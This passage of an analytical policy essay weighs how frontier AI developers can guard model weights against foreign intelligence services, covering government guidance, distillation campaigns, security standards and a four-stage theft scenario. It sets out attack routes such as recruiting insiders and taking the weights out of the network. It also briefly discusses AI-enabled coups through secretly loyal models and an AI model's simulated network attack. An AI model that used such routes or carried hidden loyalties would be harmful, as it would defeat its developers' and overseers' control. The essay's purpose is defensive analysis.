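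Another bill before the US Congress, H.R. 3919, would direct the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" for AI that could gravely threaten national security if stolen, for instance because it matches human experts at cyberattacks or at work on weapons of mass destruction. This scope is narrower than that of Section 6601, which refers to "advanced" AI without defining it. It would help the NSA concentrate on a few companies, which is useful because agencies can't personally brief hundreds of developers.

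### Briefings, shared traces and practice attacks

Agencies can help without publishing anything. In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on the use of AI by national security agencies. The memorandum speeds up that use and directs officials, including the NSA's director, to work with companies on ways to prevent the theft or copying of advanced models, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

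The Pentagon, the energy department and the intelligence agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. LexBlog's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) lists the forms of help: threat intelligence, joint practice attacks, staff vetting, shared research, and better physical and digital security for data centres. The NSA takes part through its AI security centre, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The journal also mentions a further document on sensitive matters that the government does not disclose.

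The simplest form of help is a classified briefing, in which an agency tells a few cleared employees that a foreign service is interested in their company and explains what to watch for. Those employees may not be able to pass the explanation on to the engineers who have to fix the problem, so agencies often remove everything that could reveal the source and release the rest at a lower classification. An engineer can then learn that a program needs replacing today without learning how the agency knows.

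Agencies can also share indicators, the technical traces an attacker leaves, such as a server address or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. A company loads them into its monitoring systems to check for matches. This can work within minutes and needs no clearances, provided the agency will release the indicators. It works best against attackers who reuse their tools, but an OC5 operation has the resources to use new ones.

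The law behind this exchange, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, set up a voluntary process for companies and the government to share indicators, and protected companies from some lawsuits over what they shared. It expired on 30 January 2026, and Congress was still considering its renewal in April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Companies can share information without the act, but their lawyers have more reason to object.

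Trump's June executive order created another voluntary channel, a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. The White House designed it to protect software generally, but it could also help frontier developers, since each flaw fixed is one fewer for a foreign intelligence service to use against them.

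Help with vetting could matter more. A company can check a candidate's employment history but not an intelligence agency's files. The leading American developers employ many foreign nationals, and much of the world's top AI talent comes from China, as Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports. An agency might know which few of those thousands of people a foreign service had approached or threatened. Without that information, a company may suspect everyone from the same country, which is unfair and doesn't help it find spies.

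Practice attacks, like the quarterly ones Nevo proposes, would provide the best evidence. In a joint red-team exercise, the NSA would test whether it could steal the model's weights, whereas the June order has the government test what a model can do. If the NSA's team succeeded, the result would settle whether the company's protections were proportionate.

But agencies would probably hold back their most valuable tools. A company with good monitoring might record the NSA's team exploiting an undisclosed flaw, which would make the flaw less useful against foreign targets. Passing such a test would therefore show only that a developer could resist the methods the NSA was willing to risk exposing.

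Some of the necessary relationships already exist because the agencies are customers. By mid-2025 every American intelligence agency was using models from frontier developers, typically on secure servers disconnected from the public internet, according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. The agencies therefore have experience guarding copies of these models. But guarding those copies doesn't protect the developer's original, and a thief would look for the least protected copy.

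### Rules that nobody outside can check

Outsiders can't tell whether secret requirements are strict or outdated, or whether they exist at all. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reported that the White House had discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic its framework for testing models, but didn't plan to publish the details. The columnist acknowledged that nobody would trust secret safety tests for cars or medicines, but thought the government had little to hide yet and would reasonably want to keep early knowledge of models' cyber capabilities to itself.

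Secrecy is easier to justify for rules against theft than for safety tests, because thieves can use published rules. A foreign service could use a list of a data centre's alarms to plan a break-in, whereas publishing a car's crash test doesn't make the car more dangerous. This justifies hiding the details of security guidance, but not whether the guidance exists, which companies have received it, or how many passed a test. The NSA could publish those facts with little harm to security, and congressional committees with access to classified material could examine the details.

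Intelligence agencies that also attack foreign computers have a conflict of interest, because they benefit when some flaws stay unfixed and some security products stay weak. During the design of the Data Encryption Standard, the NSA helped strengthen the cipher against a secret method of attack, but it also persuaded IBM that a shorter key would be enough. By 1998, a purpose-built machine could find such a key in under three days by trying possible keys.

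A later case did more damage to trust. In 2006, NIST published a standard that included a random number generator from the NSA. In 2007, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose the generator's constants could have kept a secret key for predicting its output. After Edward Snowden's leaks strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had done this, NIST announced in 2014 that it was removing the generator. If the NSA offered a developer security software, the developer would have good reason to ask for the source code.

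In a practice attack, the agency also learns the developer's weaknesses in detail. An American company may accept this, since the NSA is on its side against foreign spies, but its customers abroad may object, especially governments that the NSA spies on. Written limits on what information the agency may keep after an exercise would help, but only if someone outside the agency can enforce them.

Guidance also isn't binding by itself. Section 6601 requires the NSA to write guidance, but developers don't have to follow it. The partnerships under NSPM-11 are for willing companies, and the October practices are voluntary. The same economic reasons that lead a developer to spend too little on security could also lead it to decline all of this, to avoid delays and save its engineers' time. Regulators could make a restricted NSA test part of a legal minimum, but the agencies would then be supplying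 expertise to compulsory rules instead of replacing them.

Foreign developers are the hardest to fit into the scheme. The NSA centre exists to protect American systems, and the agency is unlikely to give its most sensitive knowledge to a foreign company. Mistral, a French developer, has a partnership with France's military AI agency and could ask French intelligence services for help, but France doesn't belong to the Five Eyes alliance, through which the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share much of their intelligence. A developer in a country with a small intelligence service may get little beyond the public standards, even if its models are worth stealing.

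## The case against aiming for state-proof security

A developer could accept RAND's whole account of foreign intelligence services and still decide against SL5. The defences might fail, or the model's abilities might leak by another route. The effort might also slow research too much, or leave a few people in control of a technology that outsiders could not examine.

Few people who argue against aiming for state-proof security think a baseline standard is enough. The experts who told RAND in 2024 that SL3 would stop every attacker saw no need for SL5, but SL3 demands far more than EN 304 223. The disagreement is mostly about how far above the baseline a developer should go.

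### A determined state usually gets in

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and longtime writer on computer security, argued after the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures that an attacker with enough skill, money and motivation can break into any network. History largely supports his view. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb from inside one of the most closely guarded projects of the Second World War. Stuxnet, malicious software that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant whose control systems had no internet connection. In 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools.

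Model weights are harder to guard than most secrets because the developer is always using them. Copies run on thousands of chips, engineers have to repair the machines, and answers go out to customers all day. Even SL5 exempts these production copies from full isolation.

A company can also enforce its security policy perfectly and still lose the weights, because an attacker looks for whatever the policy left out. Fuchs had permission to see the information he passed on, so he didn't have to break into anything. Commercial pressure makes this worse, because when only total isolation would give enough protection, managers are likely to reject it, buy something weaker and persuade themselves that it is equivalent.

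Supporters of SL5 can reply that "state-proof" is a poor name for the goal, because nobody can promise that a file will stay safe from every state forever. A more reasonable target is for a top-priority operation to fail 80 to 90% of the time over two years. Even that may be out of reach, but a developer can gain a great deal without reaching it. Schneier himself thought good security was worthwhile because it makes attacks harder, more expensive and riskier. If RAND is right that states run far more OC4 operations than OC5 ones, a developer that only an OC5 operation could beat would be safe from most state operations.

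The defence also only has to last as long as the secret is valuable. Suppose a state has an even chance of stealing a model within two years, and the risk is the same every month. Its chance of succeeding in the first four months is then about 11%. This calculation understates the risk, though, because an intelligence service that gets in once will try to keep its access. A recruited engineer or a hidden back door could give it the next model soon after training ends.

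### Copying a model by asking it questions

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2024 that closing American models to keep them from China would not work. He had theft by spies in mind, but a rival can also buy a subscription and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation.

The fullest official account of this practice is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an NSA, CISA and FBI advisory from 8 September 2026. The agencies accuse six Chinese companies of using millions of requests to extract billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They think the Chinese government probably knew, but do not accuse it of running the campaigns.

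| Company | Period alleged | What the agencies say it copied |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Since at least late 2024 | Reasoning, writing, legal work and agent functions, for its R1 and V3 models |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Software engineering, mathematics and reinforcement learning, for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Software engineering, customer service dialogue and image creation, for its Qwen models |
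| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Step-by-step reasoning and software engineering, for its M2 model |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Coding and agent functions, for its Step 4 model |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Step-by-step reasoning, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |

American developers restrict access from China, so the companies had to disguise themselves. According to the agencies, the companies sent requests through the developers' own APIs, cloud providers, and aggregators that hide details about the user. They also used "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that conceals where a customer is. Teams within the companies shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. If an American developer blocked one route, software switched to another. The companies also checked the quality of the answers for signs that the developer had started to tamper with them.

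In February, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges across 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. Anthropic later said that Alibaba alone had exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and writes about AI risk.

The advisory contains at least one mistake. The agencies say that DeepSeek drew on a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But their list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models. DeepSeek had released R1 early that year. It may have used the newer models for later versions, but because of the error, the advisory's details should be treated with some care.

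#### What the agencies advise

The agencies recommend that American developers detect suspicious use, strengthen identity checks, degrade the answers that suspected copiers receive, and share what they learn with each other and with cloud companies. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the warning signs, which include accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately, and coordinated groups of accounts.

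Developers can limit how much reasoning a user suspected of distillation sees, vary the style of the answers, or switch the user to a weaker model without notice. They can also add controlled noise to the outputs (differential privacy), but too much noise makes the model less accurate for everyone. Developers will find it harder to stop rivals from buying conversations that other people have had with a model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) calls this route elusive.

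#### How China and the companies replied

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the U.S. accusations as baseless the next day. According to the translation in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry called distillation a common practice, said American companies also distil Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. A Foreign Ministry spokeswoman attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

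Moonshot declined to comment on the advisory. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that the company had already told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model improved because of architectural changes, not distillation. None of the six companies immediately replied to Shepard's request for comment (*Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*, 2026).

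### What distillation copies and what it misses

Distillation can work with little data. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them to make 10,750 training examples in two languages, and using these to further train one of Alibaba's models. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes this project and reports that distillation has since spread widely in Chinese industry.

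The copy is usually worse than the original, especially if it is small. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with smaller models trained on its outputs. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Copies may also do well on the tests their makers had in mind but badly on other tasks, particularly those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

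A rival still has to build and train its own model. A model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning, in which it learns from trial and error, to reason well across many kinds of task, so the rival needs the infrastructure and chips for that too. Epoch AI, which calls the evidence patchy, guesses that distillation might let a company match another company's model using several times less computing power, but doubts that it could make up for a tenfold shortage.

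It is unclear how much of China's AI progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that distillation closes about half the gap, which would be like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

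### A lead of a few months

The other evidence that state-proof security is futile is how quickly followers catch up. From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests. The average gap was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for instance, scored 151.6 in April, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed the previous November. But the uncertainty is large enough that the plausible range for Kimi K2.6, 148 to 159, includes the central estimate for GPT-5.5.

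Other measures give longer lags. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a visual test of furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. 80,000 Hours puts Chinese models about six and a half months behind American ones, compared with the 13 months that researchers would expect from computing power alone. As *How far behind are open models?* explains, all of these figures measure how old closed models were when open ones matched them, and don't show when open models will match today's best closed models.

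If a thief could download an equally good model four months later, the theft gains roughly four months. The thief could also build an equal model, which takes less computing power the longer it waits. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. At those rates, matching a model four months later takes about 25% to 40% of the original computing power. The estimate may be too high, because some of the early models in the comparison used unusually large amounts of computing power for their ability. Even so, stolen weights lose much of their value within a year.

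But the usual four-month lag between frontier and open-weight models is measured between released models. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before release, a spy who copies it on the day training ends gets a seven-month lead over open-weight models. Rivals can't distil the model during those three months because they can't query it. A thief with the weights can also read reasoning that the developer hides from customers, and can run as many queries as the thief's own chips allow. A few months could be enough to do serious harm with a model that finds software flaws faster than defenders can fix them.

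The lag can also change. Z.AI's next flagship model missed its planned November release partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to a single unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). On 19 November a US rule also restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the gap with leading American models to widen in the near term. If he is right, stolen weights will become more valuable as other ways of catching up become harder.

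US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent takes a more comforting view of distillation, concluding that China can "never get ahead" of the United States by copying it (Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026)). This is too confident, because a company that catches up by copying can spend its own computing power on new ideas, and one of those could put it ahead.

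### The price in research and people

SL5's isolated networks and supervised access would certainly slow researchers down, but there seems to be no sound estimate of how much. The available figures don't measure this slowdown. Nevo's figure of tens of billions of dollars for secure government facilities includes buildings and probably chips that developers would need anyway, and Epoch AI expects ordinary frontier data centres to cost tens of billions each. NVIDIA's speed figures for confidential computing don't include the day an engineer might spend waiting for permission to fix a fault.

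A rough calculation shows how much security could slow research before the developer lost more of its lead than the security protected. Suppose a developer is six and a half months ahead of its foreign rivals, a theft would wipe out the whole lead, and better security would cut the chance of a theft this year from 50% to 10%. These probabilities are invented. The security would then save 40% of the lead on average, or 2.6 months. A 22% slowdown in research would lose the same amount over a year. With a four-month lead, the break-even slowdown is only about 13%.

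This calculation is as favorable to the critics as possible because it includes only the developer's competitive position. It leaves out the harm that a stolen model could do to the public, which is the main reason to protect the most dangerous models even if this slows development somewhat.

Some scientists have found heavy security intolerable. Edward Condon, the associate director of Los Alamos, resigned in 1943 after about six weeks, largely over its security rules. The laboratory still produced a working bomb in little more than two years, but it had a wartime budget and no rival companies trying to hire its staff. The same restrictions would probably hurt an AI developer more.

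The more worrying drawback is that strict vetting could make hiring harder. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and a growing number stay there to work. Most of those who go to American institutions have stayed, and Epoch AI guesses that pay is part of the reason. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Vetting could drive some of these researchers away, and any who joined a Chinese company would take valuable knowledge with them.

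The United States has made this mistake before. In 1950, it revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at Caltech, over alleged communist ties. After years of detention and surveillance, he left for China in 1955 and led its missile programme. Dan Kimball, a senior navy official at the time, later called Qian's treatment the stupidest thing the United States had ever done.

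Supporters of SL5 can answer that vetting doesn't have to exclude foreigners or cover everyone equally. Los Alamos relied heavily on scientists born abroad. The SL5 Task Force's draft reserves its toughest rules for people with the most access, and many researchers would not need that level of access. This answer seems good for most staff but less convincing for the engineers who build the training systems, because they are hard to replace and need broad access.

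### Power behind locked doors

Measures that keep spies out also keep out journalists, academics and most of a developer's own employees. Mark Zuckerberg warned in a 2024 essay that a world of closed models would probably leave a few big companies and America's adversaries with the best AI, while startups and universities went without. Meta had an interest in this argument because it was giving its models away at the time, but in April 2026 it released its Muse Spark model only through an API.

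In a related complaint, China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of turning AI into "resources exclusively for a few companies" and said the crackdown on distillation serves an industrial monopoly. The ministry was defending Chinese companies and objecting to limits on who may use commercial models, not to secrecy inside data centres.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give a more careful version of the worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A person who wants to seize power illegally has always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who might refuse. Advanced AI could do much of the work these people do. If only a handful of people can use the most capable systems, they could plan with tools nobody else has, or secretly train a model to be loyal to them. Strict secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to discover such efforts.

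Security rules can also protect a company from embarrassment. In 2024, OpenAI released former employees from exit agreements that had barred them from criticising it. Those agreements were unrelated to foreign spying, but a company with SL5-style restrictions on departing staff would have a better excuse for silencing them.

But poor security can also concentrate power. A thief who steals the weights gets the same exclusive tools without any legal restraint, and an insider who can change a model unobserved can give it a hidden loyalty. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar themselves therefore recommend strong information security, along with sharing information about what models can do more widely and giving several independent groups access to the models.

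Some SL5 measures could also restrain a company's leaders. If two authorised people must be present in a protected area and the company logs every use of the weights, a chief executive can't easily misuse a model alone. This works only if someone the chief executive can't dismiss reads the logs, but the current draft leaves much of the checking to the company.

Developers can also keep the weights secret without hiding what a model can do. They can publish test results, describe how they use their models internally, and let vetted outsiders examine the systems on site. The agencies address a smaller version of the same problem in their advice on distillation. A developer that secretly alters its model's answers to make the model harder to copy could also mislead people testing it for dangers, so the agencies recommend telling safety researchers and outside evaluators when the model changes.

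## What baseline controls would do against a state operation

Almost nobody expects EN 304 223 to keep out a foreign intelligence service on its own. A regulator can tighten the wording of any requirements that are too loose, but if the standard omits whole subjects, a developer can comply in full and still have no defence against some of the methods states use.

The table compares the European standard with RAND's SL3 and SL5 and with the SL5 Task Force's preliminary draft. "Specific" means the text names a measure an assessor could look for. "General" means the developer chooses the measure or decides whether to take it. RAND's levels are cumulative, so its SL5 column includes measures from SL4.

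| Subject | ETSI EN 304 223 | RAND SL3 | RAND SL5 | SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage and copying of weights | General: "proportionate protections" (5.2.1-4.2) | Specific: central storage on dedicated devices | Specific: isolated storage, except for production copies | Specific: weight enclaves, each in one facility (SC-7(21)) |
| Access control | General: evaluate access and identify measures (5.2.2-1) | Specific: several people approve sensitive actions | Specific: no way to recover a lost key | Specific: two people authorise operations on weights (AC-3(2)) |
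| Network isolation | Specific: separate environments for development and tuning (5.2.2-3) | General: a secure cloud network, where the developer uses one | Specific: a completely isolated network | Specific: no outside connections (SC-7) |
| Outgoing data | General: controls on attacks through the API (5.2.2-2); output checks recommended (5.2.5-4) | Specific: limits on queries from the same credentials | Specific: hardware limits on output | Specific: hardware cap on data leaving an enclave (SC-7(10)) |
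| Personnel vetting | Silent | General: an insider threat programme | Specific: occasional integrity tests | Specific: screening by sensitivity level (PS-2, PS-3) |
| Physical security | Silent | Specific: guarded or locked data centres, sweeps for devices | Specific: supervised access, device inspections | Specific: escorts and interlocking doors (PE-2(3), PE-3(8)) |
| Hardware and software supply chain | General: secure software processes (5.2.3-1); nothing specific to hardware | Specific for software (an inventory); general for hardware | Specific: in-house or extremely reliable sources only | Specific: security terms in chip contracts, inspection of parts (SA-4, SR-10) |
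| Signal leakage | Silent | Silent | Specific: added noise, constant response time | Specific: shielding and power conditioning (PE-19(1)) |
| Monitoring | Specific: logs of system and user actions (5.4.2-1); analysis recommended (5.4.2-2) | Specific: automated anomaly detection and manual review | Specific: logs protected in hardware | Specific for chips (SI-7(15)); general for staff (PM-12) |
| Independent testing | General: outside testers recommended (5.2.5-2.1) | Specific: an elite outside team with access to designs and code | Specific: attempts to extract the weights | General: exfiltration tests, with no outside tester specified (SC-7(10)) |

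The SL5 draft covers only work that takes years to prepare, so its limited entry on independent testing doesn't mean the task force thinks outside testers are unnecessary. EN 304 223 is a finished standard, so its gaps are more significant.

### What the European standard leaves out

ETSI's provisions on staff are mostly about training. Developers must teach employees about AI security and tailor the training to their jobs, but they don't have to vet employees before giving them access. The standard never mentions guards, locks, visitors or the signals that equipment gives off. A careful developer might address all of these under its general duty to manage risks. The companion guide, TR 104 128, is optional, so it can't require any of this.

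States have their greatest advantage over other attackers on these subjects. In the RAND scores that Nevo and colleagues compiled for each route to the weights, 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. Getting an agent hired by the target company scores 1 for amateurs, lone professionals and criminal syndicates, but 3 for an OC4 operation and 5 for an OC5 operation. Evading physical access controls has the same five scores. Reading stray signals scores 1 for everyone below OC4, 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5. By the individual scores, nine of the 38 routes are open only to states, although RAND's text gives the number as eight.

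These omissions are sensible for a hospital's chatbot, but a frontier developer that used EN 304 223 as its checklist would overlook the protections that matter most against a state.

The standard also never mentions multifactor authentication or encrypting the weights, two very ordinary measures that RAND includes in SL1. ETSI probably took them for granted, since one provision refers to "broader software security practices" that a company should already have. A developer that did only what the standard names would be at roughly SL1, with parts of SL2. Frontier developers surely do more, but even SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

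### A theft in four stages

Suppose a foreign intelligence service assigns an OC4 team to steal a frontier model, with a hundred people, a year and $10 million. The developer follows every provision of EN 304 223, including the recommendations, and interprets "proportionate" as a well-run software company would. The team has to win over or deceive an employee, get into the network, reach the weights and take them out. (A real operation might skip a stage or go through a supplier instead.)

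#### Winning over or deceiving an employee

Training the developer's employees would help against social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access. Employees who know about current threats are less likely to give a password to a stranger, and the standard recommends encouraging them to report security risks. This is valuable because social engineering scores 3 even for an amateur and 5 for a state.

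Training does much less against an employee who has decided to cooperate. Bribery and extortion each score 4 for an OC4 operation. The developer might have no background checks, no programme for spotting insiders, and no rule that staff report approaches from foreign officials. The training provisions refer only to AI-related threats, so staff might never have heard about recruitment by spies.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires two people to authorise sensitive operations, partly because private companies' background checks are limited. An intelligence service would then have to recruit two suitable people, or recruit one and deceive the other.

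#### Getting into the network

A developer that met the baseline would have reviewed its access controls, assessed its suppliers, followed secure software processes, and published a way for outsiders to report flaws. Together these measures would remove many of the easy ways for an attacker to get in.

An OC4 team could still exploit a zero-day it had found or corrupt a product that the developer buys, each of which scores 5. Due diligence should catch a careless supplier, but even a careful one may not know that a foreign intelligence service is inside its systems. The standard also doesn't require the developer to inspect chips or network equipment for tampering.

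A recruited employee makes much of this work unnecessary. If the employee already has access to the training systems, the team may not need to break into anything.

#### Reaching the weights

EN 304 223 probably helps most at this stage. Separate development and tuning environments would slow an intruder who got in elsewhere, and least privilege would make most stolen accounts useless for reaching the weights. The developer would also keep an inventory of its assets and securely delete data when it retired a model, which should remove some old copies.

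But the inventory provision doesn't explicitly require the developer to track every copy of the weights. Researchers make temporary copies, and training produces intermediate versions. RAND scores finding a less secure copy at 2 for an amateur and 5 for an OC4 team, one of the largest increases on its list. The developer could also lack a central store, an interface that resists copying, and a rule that a second person approve access.

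Least privilege also fails if a foreign intelligence service recruits an engineer whose job requires broad access, and it would look for such engineers.

#### Taking the weights out

Limiting customer queries and checking the model's answers would slow distillation, but would have no effect on someone who copies the model's weights.

Logs are more useful, because a transfer of a terabyte or more should stand out. The standard requires logs of system and user actions and recommends checking them for breaches. But it assigns both tasks to System Operators, the companies that deploy a model, so under a narrow reading they might not apply to the cluster where the developer trains its next model. Even with good logs, an analyst might not notice the transfer until it was over.

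The SL5 draft's hardware cap doesn't depend on anyone noticing the theft, and the underlying NIST control requires the company to test whether it can get data out. The European standard requires neither a cap nor such a test, and it doesn't cover searching people for storage devices. It does require an incident plan, which would help the developer find the intruder and warn others afterwards but would not recover the stolen file.

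#### How the stages combine

The service has to succeed at every stage, so a defence that is weak at each one can still be useful overall. The figures below are invented and assume that attempts are independent, although in reality both sides learn from a failed attempt.

| Situation (invented figures) | Success in one attempt | At least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% chance at each of the four stages | 13% | 75% |
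| Chance of getting into the network halved to 30% | 6.5% | 49% |
| Chance reduced to 40% at every stage | 2.6% | 23% |
| Chance of taking the weights out reduced to 5% | 1.1% | 10% |

Modest improvements at every stage lower the ten-attempt figure from 75% to 23%. But EN 304 223 concentrates on getting into the network and reaching the weights. It does little against recruitment or bulk copying, so its effect is probably closer to the second row than the third. The last row shows that a strong limit on outgoing data makes up for failures at every other stage, which is why RAND and the SL5 Task Force care so much about it.

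### Why the basics are necessary

The best argument for the baseline is that states use simple methods too. RAND scores exposed credentials, such as a password left in a public file, at 3 for an amateur and 5 for a state, and misconfigured systems at 2 and 3 respectively. Ten of its 38 routes, including unpatched software, weak passwords and forgotten copies, score above 1 for every grade of attacker. RAND notes that the attackers who breached the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. A fix had been available for more than two years.

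Closing these routes makes a state risk exposing its best tools, in addition to any money it spends on new ones. RAND mentions $500,000 as a plausible estimate of the price of a flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser. An intelligence service that already has one spends very little to use it again, but each use gives defenders a chance to discover the flaw and fix it for everyone. If the developer leaves a password exposed, the service can avoid that risk and save its best tools for a harder target.

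Other defences also depend on basic security. A developer cannot spot an unusual login without reliable logs, for example, or isolate a copy of the weights it has forgotten about. So it has to do much of what EN 304 223 asks before it can reach SL5.

### Why they are not enough

RAND's scores also allow a rough test of how much basic controls can do. The next table counts the routes that would be left for each grade of attacker if a company closed all ten basic routes completely, which no real company manages.

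| Attacker | Remaining routes scoring above 1 | Of these, routes with a better than 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 0 | 0 |
| OC2 | 5 | 0 |
| OC3 | 19 | 7 |
| OC4 | 27 | 10 |
| OC5 | 28 | 20 |

Perfectly implemented baseline controls would stop an amateur and leave a lone professional with five fairly poor attack routes. An OC4 team would still have 27, ten of them likely to work, including zero-days, compromised suppliers, wiretaps, bribery and extortion. These counts are rough because the scores are based on only SL1 security, and good supplier checks would lower some of them. But that can't explain the gap between five routes and 27.

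The argument from cost has a similar weakness. If basic security raises the cost of stealing from a typical AI company from $1 million to $10 million, a foreign service with $100 million can attack ten companies instead of a hundred. Making the other ninety safer is a real achievement for a baseline standard, but the frontier developers would almost certainly be among the ten still attacked.

Attacks through people are an even bigger problem for protecting algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that participants considered human intelligence threats and other non-cyber risks highly feasible for attackers of every grade, partly because employees reveal information in casual conversation. Bribery scores only 1 for amateurs seeking model weights, which are much harder to carry off.

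### What an ordinary attacker can do with AI

A baseline is cheap because most attackers aren't very skilled. These "commodity attackers" run ready-made tools against known flaws and move on if they fail. RAND's grades also rest on the assumption that skill costs money, so a lone professional with $10,000 is two grades below a state's team. AI systems weaken that assumption because they can supply some of the skill.

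In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the exercise, completing every step in three of ten attempts and 22 steps on average.

The simulated network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. The institute concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had gained access. A frontier developer with a good security team has a very different network. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, explains that safe tests can't perfectly reproduce classified networks or real crises, and recommends that evaluators disclose such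 limits. The result is still worrying for the ordinary companies that EN 304 223 is meant to help, because many of them have small, weakly defended networks.

CSIS also recommends asking which bottleneck a model removes and which human and physical constraints remain. In the four-stage theft, AI could help most with getting into the network and moving through it. The score for finding and exploiting a zero-day is 2 for a lone professional and 4 for a criminal syndicate, and the score for expanding stolen access is 3 for the professional and 5 for the syndicate. Both tasks depend mainly on skill, so a professional with a capable model might reach OC3 in purely digital work.

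AI would not give the same professional all the capabilities of a state. Of the nine routes open only to states, six depend on physical force, physical access or influence over an organisation, such as getting an agent hired or breaking into a building. AI can write a convincing job application, but it doesn't provide legal cover, a network of recruiters or the power to tap a country's cables.

RAND's 2024 scores need revising on this point. Nevo and colleagues marked seven attack routes as likely to change very quickly, including social engineering, password cracking and several attacks specific to AI. They didn't mark finding zero-days in ordinary software, which now looks like an omission. The grades would also be better if they were defined by what an attacker can do, because headcount and budget no longer predict that as well.

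The number of attackers matters as much as their skill. If ten people independently try an attack that works once in a hundred attempts, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of them succeeds. If AI makes the attack easy enough for 200 people to try, the chance rises to 87%. A company that could once ignore such an attack now needs a defence against it.

EN 304 223 requires developers to provide security updates "where possible" but sets no deadline. That was reasonable when attackers needed time and expertise to exploit a newly published flaw, but it becomes risky if an AI system can do so in hours. The standard recommends regular reviews of a company's threat modelling, so a conscientious developer should notice the change, but a small company may not know what to do about it.

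States will use these systems too. A hundred specialists with AI assistance could study more targets at once and test more ways into each. RAND's estimate that a leading state can run over 100 OC4 operations a year may already be too low. If both amateurs and states improve, a developer that keeps only baseline controls will fall further behind states and lose some of its margin over other attackers.

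Defenders also benefit, especially frontier developers, who can use their newest model to look for flaws in their own networks before anyone outside the company has access to the model. A hospital has to wait for the public version, which may refuse advanced security work. The developer keeps this head start only while the model's weights are secure.

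## Whether algorithmic secrets can be protected

A developer that protected its weights perfectly could still lose the methods that produced them. One method can exist in code, documents, chat threads and people's memories at once, so a thief could get it by copying code, stealing documents or drawing it out of staff in conversation. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't try to match particular protections to particular kinds of insight.

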